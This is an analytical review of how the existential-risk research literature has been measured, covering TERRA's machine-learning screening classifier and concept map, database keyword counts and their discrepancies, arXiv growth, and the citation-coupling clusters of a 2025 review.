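The network takes the first 200 words of each abstract, which was the average length, and drops the rest. A convolution layer, which scans short runs of neighbouring words, turns each word into a list of numbers called a word embedding. The numbers depend partly on the surrounding words, so the network can in principle distinguish "survival of human cells" from "survival of human civilisation". A final layer combines these numbers into a probability that the publication is relevant.

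A publication goes on the list if the probability reaches a chosen cut-off. A lower cut-off raises recall but lowers precision. The team chose three cut-offs, aiming for recall of 95%, 75% and 50%, and called the results three models, though all three use the same network.

| Version | Recall | Precision | Unscreened publications flagged | Relevant ones expected among them |
|---|---|---|---|---|
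| High recall | 96% | 24% | 1,258 | 305 |
| Medium recall | 75% | 33% | 696 | 233 |
| Low recall | 50% | 50% | 243 | 122 |

The recall and precision figures come from the test set. The paper reports them only as ratios, but with enough decimal places to infer possible whole-number counts. The smallest number of relevant abstracts consistent with all three rows is 146, though multiples of 146 would also fit.

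On these numbers, the high-recall version flagged 578 test abstracts, including 140 of the 146 relevant ones. Its recall is therefore 96% and its precision 24%. The medium version found 110 relevant abstracts among the 329 it flagged, and the low version found 73 among 145.

Seventy-three is exactly half of 146, and 110 is the smallest number above 75% of it, so the team probably chose the cut-offs by looking at the test abstracts. The recall figures therefore mostly reflect that choice, and the precision figures are the actual findings. The 96% also rests on only six misses, and with a sample this small the true figure could plausibly be from about 91% to 98%.

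### Is 24% precision bad?

That depends on the base rate, the share of publications that are relevant before any sorting. If almost all of them are irrelevant, even a good classifier will produce a list full of mistakes.

When the team retrained the network on 28 August 2018, 2,758 publications were still unscreened. The team assumed that 11% of them, about 303, were relevant. Somebody reading the abstracts in random order would therefore find one relevant publication in every nine. They would find one in every four on the high-recall list and one in every two on the low-recall list.

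At 96% recall, the high-recall list should contain about 291 of the 303 relevant publications. The other 967 entries would be mistakes, so the network wrongly flags about 39% of irrelevant publications. The next table keeps both rates fixed and changes only the mix of abstracts.

| Relevant abstracts per 1,000 | Correctly flagged | Wrongly flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 19 | 386 | 5% |
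| 110 | 105 | 351 | 23% |
| 300 | 288 | 276 | 51% |

The classifier is equally good in all three rows, but its precision ranges from 5% to 51%. Relevant publications were a shrinking share of TERRA's search results, so the precision of its classifier could fall every year without any change in the network.

Much therefore depends on the 11%, which is the share of publications with at least two readers that got at least two "relevant" votes. That share may not apply to the unscreened publications. The monthly emails steered readers towards papers that the classifier already favoured, which probably makes 11% too high. But volunteers often disagreed, so requiring two votes excludes some papers that belong. If at least one vote is enough, 23% of all screened publications were relevant.

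If the true share were 5%, only 138 of the unscreened publications would be relevant, so the high-recall list could not contain 305 relevant ones. If the share were 23%, 634 would be relevant, and a list containing 305 of them would have a recall of 48% instead of 96%.

Shackelford and colleagues point out that their estimate of 305 relevant publications on the high-recall list is close to the 303 they expected among all the unscreened publications. This is somewhat reassuring, but comparing all three lists is a better check. The lists come from the same set of publications, so dividing the number of relevant publications expected on each list by that list's recall should give the same total. The high- and medium-recall lists give 318 and 309, which fits an 11% base rate well, but the low-recall list gives about 245, or 9%. The error rates measured on the test set evidently don't carry over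 exactly to the unscreened publications, so 305 is a rough estimate.

The paper also doesn't explain how the team labelled publications for the test when readers disagreed about their relevance. Nearly half of the bibliography consists of such cases, so some of the network's apparent mistakes may be on papers that one volunteer would have accepted and another rejected.

### How much reading it saves

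With the high-recall list, volunteers would read 1,258 abstracts instead of 2,758, or 54% fewer. Shackelford and colleagues cite an earlier review that found reductions of 30–70% from similar methods, so TERRA's network was about average. The time saved is probably less than 54%, because a person could reject many of the skipped abstracts at a glance.

Each step towards higher recall requires reading more abstracts for each relevant publication found. Moving from the low-recall list to the medium one adds 453 abstracts and perhaps 111 relevant publications, or one in four. Moving from medium to high adds 562 abstracts and perhaps 72 relevant publications, or one in eight. Reading the remaining 1,500 abstracts would turn up about a dozen more, or fewer than one in a hundred.

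The low-recall list is fine for somebody who wants a few new papers to read each month. A systematic review needs at least the high-recall list, and Shackelford and colleagues would accept that list as a substitute for full screening only where finding every relevant paper isn't critical. They also expected machine learning to become less useful to TERRA over time unless both precision and recall improved, because many volunteers could share the reading over many years.

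The network's low precision is visible in its picks, which the website publishes separately from the human-assessed bibliography. In November 2025, one page of CSER's *All publications* listed papers on the risks of high-level artificial intelligence and on space settlement next to one on how different kinds of light affect microalgae growth. A page from a year earlier was worse, with ten entries that included a research agenda for hospice nurses, a valuation of forest leases in the Philippines and a model of nanofluid flow.

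### The concept map

TERRA's classifier scores each abstract in the search results. In April 2020, Haselwimmer tried a different way of sorting the results, using a concept map meant to show which abstracts resemble one another, so that people could see which subjects the search had brought in.

The method first counts how often each word or phrase appears in an abstract. Each one gets its own axis, so every article becomes a point in a space with very many dimensions, and articles that share a lot of vocabulary lie close together. An algorithm called UMAP then flattens this space into two dimensions while keeping neighbouring points together as far as possible. Finally, another algorithm, HDBSCAN, identifies dense groups of points and gives each group a colour.

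This can go wrong when an abstract lacks the words that would distinguish its subject. Suppose the map counts only the words "collapse", "society" and "building". An article about failed states uses "collapse" twice and "society" three times, and an engineering article uses "collapse" twice and "building" three times. A short abstract that uses "collapse" twice and neither of the other words is equally far from both articles, but UMAP still has to place it somewhere on the map.

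Haselwimmer found similar problems on the real map. Articles about structural collapse appeared near the label "Societal collapse", and most of the articles around "Pandemic" were about disasters in cities. The report attributes these problems to ambiguous words, abstracts too short to place accurately, and UMAP itself, which can push unrelated groups together when it flattens the space. HDBSCAN can't correct UMAP's errors because it runs on the flattened map, so its colours can group points that UMAP put together by mistake.

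The labels were also a problem. Haselwimmer made them by adding Wikipedia articles on 68 topics, such as nuclear winter and gamma-ray bursts, and having the software place them as if they were research papers. This noticeably rearranged the map, although the abstracts were the same and the groups were broadly similar. Little can therefore be inferred from the distance between two hazards, or from which one is nearer the centre.

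A map limited to publications with at least two "relevant" votes showed groups for climate change, artificial intelligence, insurance, a third world war, and solar flares and impacts, among others. It also showed a dense group for "doom" and "doomsday". Both words are TERRA search terms, so that group may reflect how the publications were found more than what they study.

### Filtering out the cancer papers

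The map was most useful for finding a flaw in the search. It revealed the block of 1,050 articles on cells and cancer that the search had returned partly because of the phrase "survival of human". None of these articles had two "relevant" votes. The warnings about UMAP matter less here because Haselwimmer checked the articles' subjects and votes as well as their positions on the map.

The proposed fix was a filter that removes any article containing "survival of human" and at least one of "cells", "apoptosis" (a form of cell death), "cancer" or "in vitro". It selected 494 articles, none of which had two "relevant" votes. With those removed, the big block no longer stood out on a redrawn map, although some smaller irrelevant groups appeared elsewhere.

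However, the filter caught at most 494 of the block's 1,050 articles, so the redrawn map makes it look more thorough than it was. Haselwimmer also chose the phrases by looking at the same articles used to test them. The filter would remove some papers that TERRA is meant to find, such as a future paper warning that engineered cells threaten the survival of human civilisation.

The filter would still improve the search for little effort, especially if somebody occasionally checked the papers it excluded. Dropping "survival of human" from the search would be simpler, but it could lose relevant papers that use none of the other terms. In April 2020 TERRA had not implemented the filter, and CSER's methods page still lists the phrase among the search terms and mentions no exclusions.

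Haselwimmer also suggested building separate searches or classifiers for each subject on the map, which might find papers that TERRA's general search misses. Another idea was to give the obvious rejections to beginners and the hard cases to experienced reviewers. That would suit TERRA because its volunteers agreed easily on what to reject but much less on what to accept.

### Is TERRA still running?

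Besides emailing volunteers, TERRA started publishing monthly updates in 2019. CSER's *TERRA updates 2019-2021* links to 17 of these, from July 2019 to January 2021. They include 128 papers in total, with between two and 21 in each update.

These numbers don't measure how fast the field was growing, because someone chose which papers went into each update. The June 2020 edition, which CSER posted on the Effective Altruism Forum, describes its 11 papers as a selection from those the model had identified that month. They include an argument that human extinction would wrong our ancestors even if everyone alive agreed to it, and a calculation of the minimum number of settlers needed to survive on another planet. The selection was fairly broad, since it also includes a bibliometric study of ordinary natural hazards such as earthquakes and landslides.

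The list of updates was posted in May 2023, more than two years after the last update it includes. But TERRA had not stopped. According to a note in the 2024 reprint of the paper by Shackelford and colleagues, CSER was still maintaining and updating it. In November 2025, the TERRA home page was online and described the bibliography as still growing. It advertised monthly updates "from June 2019 to today" and still invited people to join the mailing list and take part in screening.

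The bibliography may have fallen behind. Two pages from what appears to be the human-assessed list, one from September 2025 and one from November 2025, show a total of 20 entries in no obvious order. Seven date from 2024 and none from 2025. This is a small sample, but if volunteers had been keeping up, it would probably include at least one or two papers from 2025.

So the site and the bibliography were available in late 2025, and CSER said that updates were continuing. It is uncertain whether all three are still active in 2026. Downloading the bibliography and checking the dates of its newest entries would show whether it covers recent work.

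They should also expect to remove some irrelevant entries. The same 20 entries include a chapter on religion in climate fiction and an article on Victorian imperial thought, although TERRA's rules exclude work about fiction and require a focus on global catastrophe. CSER's manual clean-up evidently missed some entries.

Researchers have made some use of TERRA. Its database contributed to a chapter in *An Anthology of Global Risk* (Beard and Hobson 2024) on how to persuade pension funds and other large investors to stop financing catastrophic hazards. Four of that chapter's five authors had also worked on the TERRA paper, so the chapter is weak evidence that outsiders find the database useful. Jehn and colleagues' comparison of TERRA's growth curve with their own is better evidence.

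### What a language model could improve

TERRA's network learned from at most about 8,000 abstracts, and its only information about existential risk came from the volunteers' votes on them. Large language models, the kind of AI behind chatbots, learn from vastly more text and can follow written instructions. A rebuilt TERRA could therefore give such a model its inclusion rules directly, including the one about fiction, to apply to each abstract.

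CSER says there is some evidence that such models could improve precision and recall together, but that it may be too soon to adopt them. Given how capable current models are, that looks increasingly hard to justify as a reason not to try them, though it is a good reason to measure the results properly before letting a model reject papers on its own.

Based on the 2018 figures, a new model that kept recall at 96% and raised precision from 24% to 50% would have to cut the share of irrelevant publications wrongly flagged from about 39% to about 12%. Volunteers would then read about 580 of the 2,758 abstracts instead of 1,258, and still find nearly all the relevant ones. A model that performs well in medical reviews might not achieve this, because it is usually much clearer whether a paper reports a trial of a particular drug than whether it is about a global catastrophe.

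Measuring the improvement would be difficult with TERRA's existing labels. For each volunteer who called a publication relevant, roughly one other disagreed. A model that matched one careful reader perfectly would therefore look wrong on about half the papers that reader accepted if it were tested against the other reader. Before replacing the network, CSER would need a few hundred abstracts that several people had read and discussed until they agreed. This would be tedious, but far less work than screening 10,000 abstracts, and it would also give a better estimate of the base rate.

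### The "Doomsday Database"

Shackelford and colleagues hoped that the bibliography would lead to a "Doomsday Database" of all the available evidence on the probability and impact of each kind of catastrophe, taken from the publications. Researchers could use it to compare hazards and decide which deserve the most attention. They could also look for hazards with something in common, such as disrupting the food supply, and prepare for them together.

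TERRA was modelled on Conservation Evidence, a project that collects studies testing how well conservation measures work. Existential-risk research has no equivalent tests, because researchers cannot observe repeated human extinctions and measure how often nuclear war causes them.

The estimates that do exist are hard to put in one table. One paper might give the yearly chance of a war that kills 10 million people, while another gives the chance of extinction from any cause by 2100. Comparing these numbers would require many extra assumptions. The estimation methods also vary in quality. Beard and Hobson summarise a survey of these methods that concluded that none is perfect and that researchers should apply them more transparently. The team also counted philosophical arguments as evidence, and an argument about the value of future lives would be hard to fit into a database of probabilities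 and impacts.

Shackelford and colleagues admitted that it was difficult to see how to get from a crowdsourced bibliography to such a database. As a fallback, they proposed building a separate database for each hazard, starting with a narrower search. Neither plan appears to have got far. The 2024 reprint repeats the proposal without reporting any progress, and in November 2025 CSER still described even the bibliographies for single hazards, such as artificial intelligence and asteroid impacts, as "to be announced".

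## Keyword counts: why estimates of the field's size differ

Searching a citation database for the field's two names and counting the results is much quicker than having many volunteers screen ten thousand abstracts. Sundaram and Mani did such a search for their 2025 review, which the UN disaster-risk office and the International Science Council commissioned. Jehn and colleagues, including Sundaram, searched OpenAlex for the same two phrases on 3 July 2024.

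| Database | "Existential risk" | "Global catastrophic risk" | Either phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scopus, up to 2024 | 455 | 131 | between 455 and 586 |
| Web of Science, up to 2024 | 244 | 76 | between 244 and 320 |
| OpenAlex, up to July 2024 | – | – | 3,437 |

The last column gives ranges for Scopus and Web of Science because Sundaram and Mani searched for each phrase separately. A paper that uses both phrases appears in both searches, so adding 455 and 131 counts it twice. The number of different papers is between 455, if all 131 overlap, and 586, if none do.

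The overlap is probably substantial, since people often define one term using the other. The abstract of Jehn and colleagues' review, for example, contains both. They searched for either phrase in a single query, which counts each document once. Adding the Scopus and Web of Science totals would be a worse mistake, because the two databases index many of the same journals.

Even with this uncertainty, OpenAlex returned six to eight times as many documents as Scopus, and 11 to 14 times as many as Web of Science.

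### From 455 to 3,437

Full-text search is probably the biggest reason for the gap. Scopus searches titles, abstracts and keywords by default, according to Elsevier's help page *How is the Basic Search different from the Advanced Search?* Sundaram and Mani don't specify which fields they searched, but their low totals fit that default. According to another Elsevier page, *How can I best use the Advanced search?*, the broadest Scopus search includes reference lists and publishers' names, but not the body of the article. That search would probably have returned far more than 455 documents, since it would also pick up papers that merely cite Bostrom's *Existential Risks*.

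Jehn and colleagues used a search filter that covers titles, abstracts and, for a subset of works, full text, according to OpenAlex's *Search works*. Including full text increased the number of results about 30-fold for many OpenAlex keyword searches, so it could account for all of a six- to eightfold gap. But OpenAlex also indexes more publications than Scopus does, and the published totals don't show how much each difference contributes. Searching only titles and abstracts in OpenAlex would give a much fairer comparison.

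Document types add to the difference. Jehn and colleagues' published query has no filter for document type, year or language, so it returned every kind of document that OpenAlex holds. Limiting the results to journal articles would help only partly, because OpenAlex's labels for document types can be imprecise. *Understanding discrepancies in the coverage of OpenAlex* (2025) cites earlier work that found them less precise than those in Scopus and Web of Science.

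Web of Science totals also depend on which of its component indexes a search includes. *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* (2025), for instance, used three of them but not the Emerging Sources Citation Index, which would have added more records in other languages. Sundaram and Mani don't specify which indexes they searched.

Language probably explains little of the gap, because both phrases are English. A Spanish paper on *riesgo existencial* will appear only if it also has an English title, abstract or passage containing one of the phrases. Web of Science helps somewhat by translating foreign titles into English, as McNae notes.

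OpenAlex doesn't have a clear advantage in every language. Among documents in both OpenAlex and Web of Science, *Investigating Document Type, Language, Publication Year, and Author Count Discrepancies* found more Spanish, French and Portuguese records in OpenAlex. Chinese was the fifth most common language in Web of Science, but OpenAlex labelled only 394 of the articles as Chinese. Some of that difference may be due to mislabelling, since a manual check of 6,836 articles, summarised in *Features, advantages and limitations of an open database* (2025), found that OpenAlex labels too many documents as English.

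The different senses of "existential risk" inflate every count, but they probably inflate the OpenAlex one most, because passing uses of the term, such as calling a new tax an existential risk to small breweries, are unlikely to appear in abstracts. Some uses are also hard to classify. Jehn and colleagues cite a paper on climate change that applies the term to threats to the survival of an individual, a community, a nation or all of humanity.

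After filtering, Jehn and colleagues kept 1,105 of the 3,437 documents, or 32%. Some of the removed documents were relevant, but their reference lists had too little in common with the rest. Even so, 1,105 is about twice the Scopus total.

### Which total to quote

TERRA is a useful check on the Scopus figures because it also used Scopus. By August 2018, at least two volunteers had marked 628 of its publications as relevant. The two phrases could have returned at most 586 documents, even though that search covered six more years of publishing.

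If Sundaram and Mani used the default fields, at least 42 of TERRA's 628 publications contain neither phrase in their titles, abstracts or keywords. The real number is probably in the hundreds, since many of the Scopus results will have appeared after 2018.

The Scopus count is therefore reasonable only as a measure of how many indexed publications prominently use the field's own names. TERRA's range of 628 to 2,313 is a better starting point for estimating how many publications discuss the subject, although it stops in 2018. The 3,437 figure is the weakest estimate of the field's size and is better understood as the raw material for Jehn and colleagues' review.

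Sundaram and Mani call their analysis "crude", partly because the two terms are recent and have everyday uses, and because much of the output is grey literature. The field also lacks dedicated journals, so a researcher can't simply count everything in a known set of journals.

They also explain that counting researchers or institutions wouldn't solve the problem, because very few institutions use either term. Some relevant work comes from think tanks and centres that describe their subject as the collapse of civilisation or as longtermism, the view that improving the far future should be a priority.

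Everyday uses of the search terms make the count too high, while missed grey literature and unfamiliar vocabulary make it too low. Nobody has measured all of these effects, so we can't assume that the errors on either side of 455 are equal.

### What a subject label means

Sundaram and Mani report that most of the Scopus documents for each phrase came from the social sciences. Irrelevant results could explain this for "existential risk", since many people write about existential risks to companies or states. That explanation is less convincing for "global catastrophic risk", which has few other uses. The social sciences therefore probably do lead, at least among papers that use the field's vocabulary.

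Social scientists may not have written most of those papers, because Scopus and Web of Science generally assign subjects to whole journals, and each article takes its journal's labels. If a physicist and an engineer publish a paper on food supplies after a nuclear war in a social science journal, the database counts it as social science.

The labels can also be very broad. In Scopus, the search code for "all health sciences" covers medicine, nursing, veterinary science, dentistry, the health professions and, according to Elsevier's list, the multidisciplinary category. A paper on deflecting asteroids could therefore count as health science if it appeared in a general science journal.

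A journal can also have several labels. Clarivate's *Web of Science Core Collection Advanced Search Field Tags* gives geography, demography and sociology together as an example of its category field. A paper with all three labels counts once in each category, so the category totals can add up to more than the number of papers, just as 455 and 131 can.

A subject label is still decent evidence of where a paper was published and who was likely to read it. Finding out the authors' training would require looking at their careers or departments, and their methods would only be clear from reading the papers. With only 131 documents for "global catastrophic risk", the breakdown could also change noticeably if Scopus relabelled one or two popular journals.

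### Growth compared with what?

Both reviews found rapid growth. Sundaram and Mani describe a "drastic increase" in Scopus publications from around 2010. Jehn and colleagues' yearly totals rose from about 10 documents in 2010 to more than 150 in 2023, or about 23% a year. This rate is approximate because the 2010 count is so small. It would be 25% if the count were 8 and 21% if it were 12.

Scientific publishing as a whole also grew over this period, so some increase would have happened even if the field had only kept its share. To measure the share, a researcher can divide each year's count by the total number of documents from that year in the same database:

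$$\text{share in year } t = \frac{\text{matching documents in year } t}{\text{all documents in year } t}$$

General growth in publishing can't plausibly explain most of the rise. The field's output increased about 15 times between 2010 and 2023. If total publishing output had grown by 5% a year, it would have increased 1.9 times over the same period, and the field's share would have grown about eightfold. If the total had grown by 10% a year, the share would still have more than quadrupled.

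For a full-text search, the total should include only documents that the search could have matched. If OpenAlex had the full text of more papers from 2023 than from 2010, a search would find more passing mentions from 2023 even if authors used the phrases equally often in both years.

The spread of the vocabulary is harder to correct for. "Global catastrophic risk" came into general use only after 2008, so a researcher who had studied asteroid impacts for decades could start using the phrase in 2015 and look like a newcomer. TERRA's broader search included older words such as "doomsday", and its fitted curve rose by only 5% to 8% a year between 2000 and 2017. The number of relevant publications rose more slowly still. The periods and methods differ, but some of the 23% probably reflects new names for existing kinds of work.

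Comparing the field with science as a whole can also help explain a fall in publications. Jehn and colleagues found a clear dip in the field's output in 2020 but none in scientific publishing in general, so the cause was probably particular to this field. They suggest COVID-19, because papers on pandemics increased that year while every other group of papers shrank or stayed level. Researchers may have switched to studying the pandemic or paused publishing to help deal with it.

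Rerunning the 2024 query now would be a poor way to measure growth since then. OpenAlex still accepts the old filter, but a higher total could come entirely from its newer search rules and added records. Comparing years within a single new search would be safer, although changes in coverage could still favour some years over others.

### Counting papers in a period of AI-assisted writing

Comparisons over the last two years have an additional problem, which is clearest at arXiv, a large server where researchers post papers, usually before peer review. *Fair Moderation, Equitable Access, and AI* (Boboris, 2026) reports how many submissions arXiv received in three Septembers.

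| Month | Submissions | Average yearly growth since the previous row |
|---|---|---|
| September 2016 | 9,869 | – |
| September 2024 | 20,569 | about 10% |
| September 2026 | 40,363 | about 40% |

Boboris attributes part of the increase to AI tools that make some parts of research faster and easier. If the existential-risk literature on arXiv had doubled between 2024 and 2026, it would have grown only as fast as arXiv overall, whereas doubling between 2016 and 2018 would have been a sign of unusual interest in the subject.

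Some of the extra papers presumably report good research that people can now do more quickly. But Gault (2026), writing for the news site 404 Media, quotes arXiv's complaint about "thin papers of narrow scope" and reports that more authors are splitting one study into several articles. Repositories are also receiving more papers per author, according to Boboris, so counting the different authors each year would help show whether more people are working on the subject.

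The Scopus, Web of Science and OpenAlex searches stop in 2024, before most of this surge. Anyone extending their growth curves to 2026 will have to account for both the surge and arXiv's attempts to control it. On 1 October 2026, arXiv limited each submitter to two papers a month. Submissions still reached a record 42,152 that month, according to Times Higher Education's *Submissions to preprint server keep rising despite author cap* (2026).

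An earlier rule could instead lower the count. Gault reports that in late 2025 arXiv stopped accepting computer science review articles and position papers, which argue for a view. Both are commonly used to write about existential risk from AI, so the number of arXiv papers on the subject could fall even if researchers were writing more of them.

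## How bibliographic coupling sorted the literature into ten clusters

Jehn and colleagues downloaded 3,437 documents from OpenAlex, some of which used "existential risk" in a sense unrelated to the field. They used software to group documents that cite the same references, then looked through the groups and removed the irrelevant ones. Their review, published in *Earth System Dynamics* in July 2025, also uses the groups to describe what the field studies and how its parts connect.

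### From 3,437 documents to 1,105

The team first dropped about half of the documents because they shared no references with the main connected group. It then dropped documents with only weak links to the rest, and clusters of five or fewer documents.

Each of the nine authors then received lists of the documents in the remaining clusters, read the titles and abstracts, and independently wrote a short description of every cluster. They agreed on names and removed eight clusters that a majority considered irrelevant, such as one whose documents used "existential risk" in connection with a person's illness. They divided up the rest for closer reading and removed three more small clusters that had very few relevant documents.

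Half of 3,437 is about 1,700, so everything after the first cut removed roughly 600 documents.

The vote was necessary because coupling measures similarity, not relevance. Papers on how patients cope with a serious illness probably cite many of the same sources, so they form a tight cluster that no rule about weak links would remove. Some of the irrelevant clusters were also fairly big. The vote removed clusters 6, 7 and 8, and VOSviewer, the program the team used, normally numbers clusters from largest to smallest.

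The cluster numbers run to at least 23. Taking away 11 leaves at least 12, but the review describes only ten, and Jehn and colleagues don't explain the difference. They may have merged some clusters. One missing cluster may have been about effective altruism, since the review's section on minor themes mentions a dozen works on that movement.

### Relevant work in the unconnected half

A document can be unconnected because it draws on a different literature or because its reference list in OpenAlex is wrong or missing. Jehn and colleagues acknowledge both causes. They looked through the unconnected documents by hand and discuss about two dozen they considered important.

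Missing reference lists probably explain many of these. One is a 2021 paper by Cremer and Kemp that criticises the field's definitions, philosophy and methods. Such a paper would normally cite some of the same work as the rest of the field. Another is Carlsmith's 2022 analysis of existential risk from AI. A third is a 2024 model by Jehn and others of how catastrophes would affect the food trade, which should have shared many references with the review's cluster on food.

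The review describes these unconnected works in its text, but its charts use only the clustered documents. Most of the important unconnected works fit best with the field's general and conceptual writing, and many are books, so the charts probably understate the amount of such writing. Criticism of the field is also a large group among the unconnected works, so someone who relied on the charts could easily conclude that there is less internal disagreement than there is.

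### How shared references become link strengths

The simplest form of coupling counts the references that two documents share. Jehn and colleagues used fractional counting, which gives less weight to popular references. If $n$ documents in the collection cite a reference, it adds $1/n$ to the link between any two of them. The strength of the link between documents $i$ and $j$ is therefore

$$s_{ij}=\sum_{r\,\in\,R_i\cap R_j}\frac{1}{n_r}$$

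where $R_i$ is the reference list of document $i$, and $n_r$ is the number of documents that cite reference $r$.

If 200 documents cite Bostrom's 2002 paper, that shared citation adds only 0.005 to the link between any two of them, whereas an obscure report that only two documents cite adds 0.5 to the link between them. This weighting makes sense because two people who cite the same obscure report are probably working on the same problem, while almost anyone in the field might cite Bostrom for a definition.

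Suppose four new papers, A to D, all cite reference r2, and A and B also cite r1. Four papers cite r2, so it adds 0.25 to every link. Two cite r1, so it adds 0.5 to the link between A and B. That link has a strength of 0.75, while A's links to C and D each have a strength of 0.25.

Adding up all of a document's links gives its total link strength, which is 1.25 for A. There is also a shortcut. A reference cited by $n$ documents links each of them to $n-1$ others, at $1/n$ per link, so

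$$T_i=\sum_{r\,\in\,R_i}\frac{n_r-1}{n_r}$$

For A, r1 contributes 1/2 and r2 contributes 3/4, which again makes 1.25.

### Does the cut-off require two shared references or three?

Jehn and colleagues removed documents with a total link strength below 2, which they describe as documents that share only a single reference with all the others. This suggests that two shared references were enough to keep a document in.

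Under the formula above, a document needs at least three shared references to reach 2, because each one contributes $(n-1)/n$, which is always less than 1. Three are sufficient only if enough other documents cite them. For example, three references that are each cited by three documents add up to exactly 2. If a document shares each reference with just one other document, it needs four.

The explanation would be correct if the software divided by $n-1$ instead of $n$. Every shared reference would then add 1 to the total, however many documents cite it. This would also fit the team's statement that a document's total link strength can be as large as its number of references, which is impossible if the software divides by $n$.

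| | Dividing by $n$ | Dividing by $n-1$ |
|---|---|---|
| Link A–B | 0.75 | 1.33 |
| Link A–C | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Link A–D | 0.25 | 0.33 |
| Total for A, and for B | 1.25 | 2 |
| Total for C, and for D | 0.75 | 1 |

With a cut-off of 2, the first version removes all four papers, but the second keeps A and B. The software probably used the second version, since it fits two separate statements. If so, the description of the formula is slightly wrong. Jehn and colleagues have published their data and code, so recalculating a few totals would show which version the software used.

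The difference mainly affects papers at the edge of the field, since a typical paper on existential risk will share dozens of references with others. A law article that cites only Bostrom's 2002 paper, Toby Ord's book *The Precipice* and court cases would be included under one version and excluded under the other.

The cut-off also removes some relevant work under either version. Jehn and colleagues justify it by saying that documents below it have no direct relation to the topic. But an engineer's paper on preventing a global catastrophe is directly related to the topic, even if it cites only one work from the field.

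### How the software draws the clusters

VOSviewer groups documents with a technique based on modularity, which compares the strength of each link with the strength expected by chance. A document with many strong links will have some overlap with almost every other document, so the expected strength of a link depends on the total link strength of both documents.

Suppose one document has a total link strength of 10, another has 20, and all documents' totals add up to 2,000. If links formed at random in proportion to these totals, the expected strength between the two would be about 10 × 20 / 2,000, or 0.1. An actual strength of 0.5 would be a good reason to put them in the same cluster, while 0.02 would be a reason to separate them. The software looks for the grouping that puts as many stronger-than-expected links as possible inside clusters.

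The number of clusters depends partly on a resolution setting, with higher values splitting the literature into more and smaller groups. Jehn and colleagues used the default values and don't mention trying others, so it is hard to know which clusters would still appear under a different setting. A large, tightly linked cluster probably would, but a small one might merge with its neighbour.

Each document also has to go into exactly one cluster, which suits broad works badly. *The Precipice*, a general book about threats to humanity, ended up in the food security cluster. Jehn and colleagues suggest this may be because the book and the cluster are both very interdisciplinary. But the algorithm uses only references, so a more direct explanation is that the book shares many sources with papers on volcanoes and nuclear winter. Bostrom and Cirkovic's *Global Catastrophic Risks* is in the governance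 cluster, but Eliezer Yudkowsky's chapter from it, on biases in judging risk, is in the reasoning cluster.

Bibliographic coupling suited this collection better than co-citation would have. More than 150 of the documents date from 2023, and few later papers could have cited them by July 2024, when the team downloaded the data. Coupling could place these documents without those citations, as long as OpenAlex had their reference lists.

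### The ten clusters

To describe each cluster, the authors read the documents that scored highest on citations, total link strength and OpenAlex's measure of relevance to the search. Their descriptions therefore reflect the prominent works in a cluster, which may not be typical of the rest.

The Foundations cluster contains most of the general and conceptual writing, including Bostrom's 2002 definition of existential risk and his 2013 argument for making its reduction a global priority. It also contains the 2020 paper on TERRA and a 2018 paper by Avin and colleagues that classifies catastrophes by the critical systems they affect, how they spread around the world, and how prevention and mitigation fail.

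In the Artificial intelligence cluster, Turchin and Denkenberger's 2020 taxonomy distinguishes AI that cannot improve itself, AI that has begun to improve itself, and AI that has been improving itself for a long time and far exceeds human abilities. Critch and Krueger's 2020 overview classifies dangerous scenarios and summarises research on possible solutions. Some papers in the cluster argue that the risk is overstated, and others discuss whether AI systems could deserve moral consideration, so the cluster's size reflects interest in the subject more than agreement about the danger.

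The defining work of the Climate change cluster is probably a 2021 study by Richards and colleagues. They turned a literature review into a set of feedback loops and identified food insecurity as the most worrying route from climate change to global catastrophe. Only two documents in the cluster examine what an existential risk from climate change would be. In one, Xu and Ramanathan (2017) judge the risk by temperature alone, calling warming of more than 3°C catastrophic and more than 5°C worse than catastrophic.

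The Governance cluster's name is slightly misleading, because its most common theme is geoengineering, especially proposals to cool the planet by reflecting sunlight back into space. Other papers on reflecting sunlight appear in the Climate change cluster, and at least one is in Foundations, so anyone looking for all of them would have to search all three clusters. The Governance cluster does contain important work on governance, such as Wiener's 2016 paper on the "tragedy of the uncommons", which argues that people neglect extreme risks partly because they have never experienced them.

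The Global resilience and food security cluster is much more coherent, since nearly all of it builds on two works from 2015. Denkenberger and Pearce compared the cost-effectiveness of foods that people could produce after a catastrophe, and Baum and colleagues mapped ways to make the food system more resilient. Later papers examine options such as protein from microbes and food from leaves, mostly for disasters in which volcanic ash or smoke from a nuclear war blocks the sun.

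In the Pandemics cluster, Doran and colleagues (2024) treat pandemics explicitly as a global catastrophic risk and look for lessons in past pandemics, and Rietveld and colleagues (2024) do something similar with COVID-19. But most of the other studies use "existential risk" only as a general description of how dangerous pandemics are. One of these is a history of face masks that begins with the Manchurian plague of 1910–11.

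Another cluster covers transhumanism, the idea that people should use science to overcome the limits of human bodies and minds. Its central work is a 2010 paper by Persson and Savulescu, who argue that biologically enhancing people's moral behaviour, if it became possible, could help reduce the risk of catastrophe. Jebari argued in 2014 that another transhumanist goal, longer lives, could increase the risk because faster population growth would put more stress on the environment. Jehn and colleagues admit that the topic isn't directly about understanding or managing these risks, and that some of the cluster's articles are irrelevant.

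The other three clusters are looser. The "risk management and mitigation" cluster includes Topper and Lagadec's 2013 work on interconnected "mega-crises" and Mignan and Wang's 2020 study of how one catastrophe can lead to another. The "reasoning and risk" cluster includes Yudkowsky's chapter and a 2019 paper by Schubert and colleagues, both about why people underestimate dangers they find hard to imagine. The "emerging biotechnologies, emerging futures" cluster includes a 2020 exercise by Kemp and colleagues to spot important developments in bioengineering early, and a 2019 workshop report by El Karoui and colleagues on the technology's risks and benefits. Several papers in this last cluster aren't about catastrophe.

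Nuclear war has no cluster of its own, even though it is one of the field's oldest concerns.

### Which clusters overlap

Jehn and colleagues measured the overlap between two clusters by adding up the strengths of the links between their documents. The two largest overlaps are those of Foundations with Climate change and with Artificial intelligence. Jehn and colleagues suggest these overlaps are large because many early researchers were particularly interested in AI. That could explain the overlap with Artificial intelligence, but not the one with Climate change.

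Size could explain part of both, since the AI and climate clusters have the most papers. Two clusters of 200 documents each have 40,000 possible links between them, while two clusters of 50 have 2,500. If the average link were equally strong, the larger pair would have 16 times as much overlap. Dividing each pair's total overlap by its number of possible links would show which clusters are unusually close for their size.

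The strong overlap of Foundations with Global resilience and food security is easier to interpret, because the food cluster isn't one of the two largest and the people who started that line of research were directly inspired by the foundational works. The remaining smaller clusters each overlap most with a cluster other than Foundations. This fits the review's finding that many fields mention existential risk as a point for discussion without making it their main subject.

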